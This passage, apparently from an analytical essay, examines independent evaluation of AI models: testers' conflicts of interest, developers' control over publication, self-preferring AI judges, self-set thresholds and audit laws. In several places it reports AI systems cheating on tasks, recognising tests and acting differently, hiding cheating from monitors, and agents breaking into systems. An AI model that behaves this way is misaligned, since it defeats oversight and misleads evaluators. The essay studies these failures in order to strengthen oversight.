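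METR, one of the main outside testers, is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. It tries to stay independent by relying on donations, taking no money from AI companies and refusing donations from employees of the leading developers. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them heavily for free, for both its research and its evaluations.

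Apollo Research asks the companies it tests to pay a market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses any payment that depends on the outcome and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and promises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on results.

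That promise does not remove the conflict of interest. Moody's and S&P had no known agreement to give their credit-rating clients better ESG ratings, but those clients' ESG ratings still rose. If a tester earned 40% of its income from one developer, its staff would know that they could lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. METR avoids this risk, but a developer could still withdraw METR's early access to new models. Nobody has shown that the threat of losing income or access has changed the result of an AI evaluation.

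Donors can also influence evaluators. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, to Epoch AI, a non-profit that tests models and studies trends in AI. Relying on a large donor is a different problem from capture by the rated party, unless the donor also has a stake in an AI company.

### What testers may publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers. One requires testers to get written approval before publishing research based on their work for the company. It also treats the outputs of unreleased models, and anything testers produce by using them, as confidential. Another exempts academic findings about the publicly released version and lifts confidentiality from most other information after two years. A tester who found a fault in an early version might therefore have to find it again in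 the released product to publish without permission.

METR (2026) disclosed in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". After METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, METR employee Sato listed what METR had left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of this affected its conclusions.

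METR has also published unwelcome findings. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about use of the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. In separate exercises in 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported new weaknesses in both.

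So companies do not always suppress criticism. It is hard to know how often they do, because outsiders can't count the reports that companies blocked. The companies that gave METR access may be the ones with the least to hide. Researchers found inflated ESG ratings by comparing a rater's clients with thousands of other cases, but there are too few AI developers and evaluators for a similar study.

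Companies' private testing on Chatbot Arena is clearer evidence of influence on published results, although the organisers allowed it, so the companies did not have to pressure them.

### Evidence from the companies

Company grades depend heavily on what companies choose to write down. The transparency index scores only disclosure, and SaferAI rates frameworks that the companies wrote. The AI Safety Index also uses outside tests and incident reports, but the Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, has sent companies a questionnaire as well. Outsiders can't calculate how much a company's answers raised its score.

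Evaluators with deeper access still need the company's data. METR notes that the Anthropic report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, only some of which METR saw. A reviewer would have more trouble finding a survey that the company never mentioned than a miscounted answer in one it disclosed.

However, a developer that supplies the test data is not guaranteed a good result. OpenAI provided the malicious requests when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5. The institute still found a single method of attack that made the model give harmful answers to those requests, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

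### Specifications, methods and AI judges

Anthropic and OpenAI each write the document used to judge their own models, Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A compliance test can show that a model behaves as its developer wants, but not that the developer wants the right things. A developer could also raise the score by editing the document. If a model complies with 85 of a specification's 100 clauses and the developer deletes ten of the clauses it breaks, the same model's compliance rises from 85% to 94% (85 of 90).

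There is no public evidence that a developer has edited its specification for this purpose. Developers also have a good reason to write specifications, since somebody has to decide what a product should do. If developers publish them, critics can dispute the standard separately from the model's compliance with it.

Developers also advise outsiders on how to test. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding tool. It hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards. The advice has technical merit. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests of computer-security skills, performance improved by up to 59% when models could process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million. A tester who allows too few tokens could therefore mistake a dangerous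 model for a safe one.

OpenAI's guidance tends to make its models look more capable, which can be good advertising but can also trigger stricter safeguards. A developer's guidance would be more worrying if it made dangerous abilities harder to find.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one choice of method. METR measures the length of a software task by the time a person would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. A less independent evaluator could have published only the figure its client preferred.

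A developer can also supply the rater, by using its own AI model to grade answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often recognise their own writing, and that training them to recognise it better made them favour it more. A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) allowed for this by using human experts' ratings of the same answers, and still found that some of the nine AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same family.

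Even a small bias could change a ranking. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 100 questions, and 40 of the comparisons are too close to call. If a judge from the first model's family gives it 28 of those 40, and the other 60 split evenly, the first model wins 58 to 42.

These studies are evidence of an effect on scores, which can occur without anyone intending it. The judge models they used are now old, and current ones may be more or less biased. The bias still matters for tests such as OpenAI's, in which GPT-5 Thinking graded itself and other OpenAI models. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using judges from several developers and checking a sample of their grades against grades given by people.

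### Limits that companies set themselves

In its safety framework, a developer chooses the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous. The developer can revise that level and usually decides whether a model has reached it. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, for example, but OpenAI had defined that level.

Suppose a company promises extra security for any model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. Its next model completes 60%, so the company decides that the tasks were easier than it had thought and raises the threshold to 70% before releasing the model. This may be an honest correction, because developers set these thresholds with little experience of the dangers. But the company also saves money and time by avoiding the extra security, and an outsider who sees only that the model is "below the threshold" will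 not know that the company raised it.

Four developers have used this power to weaken or drop their promises to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An AI developer can often change its own limit without anyone's permission, whereas the drug industry had to persuade ministers to raise NICE's threshold.

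### The developers' reasons for control

Developers have good reasons to restrict testers. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals, and companies share trade secrets with testers during an evaluation. METR itself thinks it is very reasonable for a developer to check a report for confidential information before publication.

Hackers also target outside testers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. To limit the danger, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models (METR, 2026).

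Developers also have expertise and equipment that outsiders lack. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could have repeated the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

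These arguments justify keeping technical details secret and relying to some extent on the developer's experiments, but not a right to block general conclusions. An evaluator can usually state such a conclusion, for example that a company's evidence is inadequate, without revealing a secret.

### Proposals for independent audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose replacing individually negotiated terms with a system of audits. They accept that many details should remain confidential, but object that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, with access to staff, training processes and records of decisions. Particularly sensitive material might go only to a few auditors working on the company's premises.

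The proposal has four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, they get more non-public information and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

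To protect auditors from pressure, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, which could gain work or influence from such a system.

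*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on who writes the standards. It argues that fixed standards are "actively harmful" because they multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that earlier tests had not covered.

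Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods and give a say to the people whom AI systems may harm. Auditors would inspect how a company collects data, trains models and makes decisions, because someone can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the finished model. The proposal draws on similar bodies in accounting, medicine and nuclear power, but notes that companies have sometimes captured the bodies that regulate medicines. An AI board would face the same danger, since many of the experts it needed would work, or have worked, for developers. Frequent revisions would also make it harder to compare audits from year to year.

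### Outside evaluation in law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. It also lets the European AI Office test models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, wrote earlier in 2026 that the office would gain binding enforcement powers on 2 August. A voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but the Act does not require every developer of these models to hire one. The UK has no comparable duty, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers.

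No American state yet requires AI developers to undergo annual outside audits. Illinois passed the first such requirement in July 2026, but it doesn't take effect until January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law covers companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that auditors must pass a check for conflicts of interest. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

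Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that two California laws signed in September set criteria for independent verification organisations and require a state register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without clear national standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the law partly avoids this by having auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. The company that raised its hacking limit from 50% to 70% could therefore pass, but it would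 have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

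## Which failures should recur with AI

The case for expecting AI value metrics to fail as earlier ones did is an argument from analogy:

1. The earlier failures followed from conditions that an observer can identify.
2. AI value metrics meet those conditions.
3. No difference between AI and the earlier cases removes the effect.
4. AI value metrics should therefore fail in similar ways.

Five conditions matter most: people disagree about what the metric should measure, no later event shows whose score was right, a bad score harms the rated party, the rated party controls the data, and someone keeps searching for ways to raise the score. Disagreement about what to measure leads to disputes over weights, and raters' scores also diverge if no outcome can show who is right. High stakes lead to gaming and give the rated party a reason to capture the rater.

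Disuse has nearly the opposite cause to gaming, since officials tend to ignore a number when nothing depends on it. A metric is therefore unlikely to suffer badly from both at once. Bevan and Hood's comparison of ambulance services fits this pattern. They found gaming in England, where star ratings applied, and little response to the target in Wales, where they did not.

### Whether the conditions cause the failures

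Most of the evidence for a causal link comes from histories, which can't rule out other explanations. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories have to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly chose half of 473 such factories to stay under this arrangement. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also linked the auditors' pay to accuracy.

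Under the usual arrangement, 29% of the auditors' reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Auditors in the new scheme were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly in the new scheme, so better hiring does not explain the improvement. The factories in the new scheme then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest reduced it most. This is strong evidence that a rater's incentives affect the rating, at least where instruments can measure the true value.

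It is less clear how often metrics fail. Soviet nail factories and body counts are famous because they went badly, so a list of famous cases makes failure look more common than it is. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) looked for failures systematically, using data on the four-hour emergency target from all 155 English hospital trusts. They found that waiting times fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

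This is hard to reconcile with the reports of patients kept waiting in ambulances. Hospital data could miss practices that staff did not record, and patients remembered longer waits than hospitals reported. But if gaming had done serious damage everywhere, a study of every trust would probably have found some sign of it.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the same target distorted medical decisions but also saved lives. Doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. The target shortened affected patients' time in the emergency department by 21 minutes, and mortality fell by 14%. Gruber and colleagues think the shorter waits reduced mortality, not the extra admissions.

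Campbell himself named two American measures that seemed relatively immune to distortion, the census and the cost-of-living index. The cost-of-living index is the better counterexample to his law, since it was already a regular part of political decisions. Politicians had made so little use of the census that its apparent immunity is only weak evidence against the law.

Campbell wanted researchers to study why such measures held up, but did not himself explain why the index had. It probably held up partly because the people with most to gain from it do not supply the data. Government statisticians collect the prices, and a grocer has no reason to misreport the price of bread to raise someone else's pension. Interests also conflict, because a worker whose wages follow the index wants it high and the employer wants it low.

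High stakes alone are therefore not enough to predict gaming. The rated party must also be able to change the score with less effort than it would take to improve. This is more likely when the work is hard. *Explaining Effort Substitution in Performance Systems*, which followed 62 high schools in one district for five years, found that schools with more difficult tasks were more likely to neglect work that earned no reward. It also found partial evidence that a strong sense of mission reduced this neglect. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were also working on very hard tasks.

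### How closely AI metrics match

Reward models meet almost all the conditions. People disagree about which answers are better, often nobody can find out later who was right, and training is a search for higher scores. Published behaviour tests meet most of them too. A good result can help a developer sell a model or justify releasing it, and the developer often runs the test and decides what to publish.

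Nobody is obliged to act on company grades, so they are more like the social indicators than like NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold.

Some AI constructs also have outcomes that raters can check. If raters disagree about how often an agent will delete files without permission, a company can count the deletions and see who was right, just as credit raters can check their predictions when a borrower defaults. There is no such outcome to check for whether a chatbot discusses abortion fairly. Overseers also can't rely on outcomes to judge the risk of a catastrophe, because they need the answer before the catastrophe happens.

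### What is different about a model

An AI model is much easier to examine than a hospital. A tester can ask the same question a thousand times, change one word, and try again on an identical copy. Repetition removes most of the random variation from a score, so raters who test the same behaviour should disagree less than ESG raters do, but repetition does not correct a badly chosen question.

Researchers can also partly inspect a model's internal states, which no inspector could do with a hospital manager. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this when it audited Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of these states suggested that the model had recognised a test and that this had affected a choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%.

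But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. The effect could be large. Suppose the model misbehaved in 2% of all transcripts, and only in the 57% where recognition had not affected a choice. If, without recognition, it would have misbehaved just as often in the other 43%, its true rate is 2% / 0.57, or about 3.5%. If it would have misbehaved in all of that 43%, its true rate is 45%. The true rate could also be below 2% if the model sometimes misbehaved because it misunderstood what a test was for, which is a plausible reading of Hsu and Arnesen's results.

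Experiments can narrow this range. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. A regulator can't remove hospital managers' knowledge that the government is measuring waiting times in a given week. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured. For example, a model that no longer mentions a test might still respond to its format.

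Other differences make AI harder to oversee. Models change quickly, and Chow's report on Chinese models suggests that they can learn to recognise tests within months. A test could go out of date before outsiders finish checking it. A flaw in a model is also present in every copy people use, whereas a manager who falsifies records affects one hospital's figures.

On balance, the differences should help testers deal with chance variation in results and with developers who prepare a model for particular questions. They do little to resolve disagreements about values or to reduce a developer's influence over its evaluators, because those problems arise between people. They could help or hinder testers when models game tests, depending on whether testing methods improve faster than models' ability to recognise tests.

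### How strongly to expect each failure

| Failure | Expectation for AI | Closest earlier case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Likely for company grades, very unlikely for training scores | Social indicators | Regulators, insurers or large customers regularly change decisions because of a grade |
| Disputed weights | Almost certain | QALYs | Groups with different values independently choose similar weights |
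| Divergence | Very likely for broad concepts, less so for specific behaviour | ESG ratings | Independent raters agree closely about dozens of equally capable models |
| Gaming | Almost certain in training, likely by developers | ESG ratings, but only loosely | A test predicts real conduct as well after developers start to aim for it as before |
| Value capture | Possible, with little evidence so far | Social indicators, through the Human Development Index | Developers often reject a high score when users' experience contradicts it |
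| Capture | Likely, but usually mild | ESG ratings for evaluators, QALYs for thresholds | Evaluators' verdicts do not soften once they depend on a developer |

American reformers' figures went largely unused well before the 1970s. Around 1910 the Russell Sage Foundation, a charity, paid for a survey of industrial conditions in Pittsburgh, and other cities wanted their own. Cobb and Rixford report that more than 2,000 local surveys followed, with political results that seldom met the organisers' hopes. In 1933 a committee set up by President Hoover published *Recent Social Trends*, which was over 1,500 pages long but offered little help with the Depression. The organisers of the local surveys expected the facts to move public opinion. Publishers of AI scorecards rely on a similar hope, so their scores will probably go largely unused too. Illinois's audit law could prove this prediction wrong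 if officials there act on what auditors find.

Disputes over weights are almost certain because data cannot establish how much safety a gain in helpfulness is worth. Berg, Jay and colleagues point out that an ESG formula could be used to calculate how many more tonnes of carbon a company may emit for each woman it adds to its board while keeping the same score. A single score for an AI model implies a similar exchange rate between helpful answers and harmful ones. The dispute matters most when the weights are part of a reward model, because they then affect the answers users get, much as the values in a QALY affect which medicines patients get.

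The table's entry on divergence specifies independent raters and equally capable models. Without these conditions, raters could agree because they borrowed one another's indicators or measured general capability instead of safety.

Researchers have produced gaming in training experiments many times, so the main uncertainty is how much of it remains in the products people use. None of the three earlier cases is a close guide to this, and hospital targets are a better guide to developers' own conduct. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, offer a way to find out how much gaming remains. They estimate how closely a measure tracks an organisation's true goal before and after the measure starts to count. An earlier version, *A General Test of Gaming* (Courty and Marschke, 2004), treats a fall in the correlation as a sign of gaming and reports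 some evidence of such a fall in a public-sector organisation.

The same method could work for AI. Suppose testers score 20 models on how careful they are with files, and the scores correlate at −0.8 with the rate of unauthorised deletions in real use. Developers then start to advertise their results. A year later, the correlation across 20 new models is only −0.3. The new models may be more careful on average, but the test has become much worse at separating careful models from careless ones. The correlation could also have fallen simply because the models became more similar, which tends to weaken correlations. To check, a researcher would need data on real use, which developers hold. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its safety tests and real use, according to Hsu and Arnesen.

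An AI company's own staff are the clearest candidates for value capture. A team that set out to build an honest assistant could come to care only about the assistant's honesty score. There is little direct evidence that this happens, and OpenAI's decision to deduct points for long medical answers is weak evidence against it.

Capture of AI evaluators will probably be mild because they have reputations to protect, and the ESG raters bought by Moody's and S&P raised their clients' ratings by only about 17% of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would be very hard to detect in AI because there are only a handful of leading developers. A simple comparison would need about 540 independent ratings of clients and 540 of non-clients to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a failure to find bias would not be reassuring. The pressure on thresholds is more direct than it was with NICE because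 AI developers set their own.

### Several imperfect indicators

Campbell noted that many commentators, including himself, expected several measures to be harder to corrupt than one, as long as everyone recognised that all of them were imperfect. He added that V. F. Ridgway, who wrote about performance measures in 1956, doubted this.

The accounting professor James R. Martin summarizes Ridgway's reasons. Single measures distorted people's work. For example, law enforcement investigators with a quota of eight cases a month rushed through easy cases at month's end and left urgent ones waiting. But with several measures, staff had to guess whether a gain on one was worth a loss on another. A weighted total removes the guesswork, but the one the US Air Force used reportedly caused low morale and hostility between crews.

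Both men may be right, because they were considering different uses. Ridgway's examples mostly concern measures used as targets. An overseer who only wants to detect a problem gains more from a second measure, as researchers did when they compared police records with surveys of victims. If two monitors each miss 40% of a model's cheating and their misses are independent, only 16% escapes both. But they may miss the same 40% if both rely on the model's written reasoning.

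Combining the measures into an index loses some of this benefit. THIS Institute, a health care research centre at Cambridge, warns that a problem with one indicator can make the whole index meaningless. But separate results take longer to read, and Cobb and Rixford argue that a few compelling indicators have more influence than a long list.

Campbell wanted evaluators to collect the opinions of a programme's staff, its clients and their families. If those opinions contradicted the numbers, evaluators were to distrust the numbers until someone could explain why. An AI company could run the same inexpensive check by comparing its metrics with complaints from users and its own engineers.

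### Outside evaluators

Outsiders have exposed problems that insiders had reason to ignore. An outside evaluator found that the Texarkana contractors were teaching the test. Campbell reports that the teachers' union was the watchdog in a later scheme in Seattle. The union presumably had reasons to distrust contractors who did teachers' work, so an evaluator with an opposing interest can be useful too.

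But the Gujarat auditors were also outsiders. Their teams had to requalify every two years, firms could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and anyone who filed inaccurate reports risked disqualification. False reporting was still widespread. An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors probably never took them. Illinois's new law has the same basic weakness, because each AI developer will hire its own auditor. The law's conflict-of-interest checks may not make up for this.

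An AI version of the Gujarat reform would have a public body choose each auditor at random, pay a fixed fee from a fund that all developers finance, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. This would cost more than letting developers shop for a cheap audit. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, so the public body might also pick an auditor without the right expertise.

Duflo and colleagues could not isolate the effect of each part of their reform, so a government that copied only the cheapest part might gain little. Repeat visits also work best when there is a physical quantity to measure. Two teams testing the same factory's waste water can expect similar readings, but they could honestly disagree about whether a company's safety policy is adequate.

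### Secret and changing tests

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) mathematically model what happens when an employer keeps secret how much each task counts towards a worker's reward. The worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. A worker who knows how much each task will count can concentrate on the easier one. If the employer keeps this secret, a cautious worker will put effort into both, but will also bear more risk, because the reward depends partly on what the employer happens to have chosen.

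Keeping the choice of tests secret can discourage an AI developer from preparing for only part of an evaluation. Suppose an auditor picks ten behaviours at random from a published list of 100 and tests the model on those. A model that fails on 50 of the 100 has less than a 0.1% chance of passing all ten tests, but a model that fails on only five has a 58% chance. Random secret tests are therefore good at deterring general neglect but much worse at finding rare faults, even though a rare fault may be the most dangerous.

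Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. If testers change the questions every year, a higher score may only mean that the new ones are easier. Testers can reduce this problem by repeating a few old questions, though developers may have learned them.

Keeping the questions secret does not hide that they are a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an open tool that measures how easily models can tell a given test from real use. Testers could use it to find and rewrite the most recognisable tests. They would have to repeat this for each new model, since a later one may notice clues that today's models miss.

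### A monitor kept out of training

Campbell also suggested reducing the pressure on a measure by evaluating programmes rather than the people who run them, because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation. AI researchers could similarly test one training method on several companies' models without ranking the companies. Developers would have less reason to resist the evaluation, but customers would not learn which model to buy.

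His explanation of why people trusted Chicago's census also suggests keeping at least one measure with no reward attached. In AI, this would be the second monitor that Hochberg recommends keeping out of training. Most of the evidence that this separation works comes from experiments and simulations, so it is uncertain how well it would hold up over several generations of models.

Developers can also undermine the separation by accident. Suppose a company never trains on its monitor, but makes ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags. Nine versions each cheat on 5% of tasks, and the monitor catches 80% of these cases, so it flags 4% of tasks. The tenth cheats on 8% of tasks but hides it well, so the monitor catches only a quarter of the cases and flags 2% of tasks. The company therefore releases the version that cheats most.

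The separation also slows development when the monitor works. Penalising the cheating it finds could teach the model to hide it, so the developer has to repair the task instead, and a company in a hurry to release a model will be tempted to use the quicker penalty. But a monitor that affected no decisions would be as useless as the federal volumes of social indicators. Developers could let it delay a release or start an investigation, but these decisions also put some pressure on the measure. They would therefore need to compare the monitor regularly with a new one, and replace it if the new one finds much more cheating.
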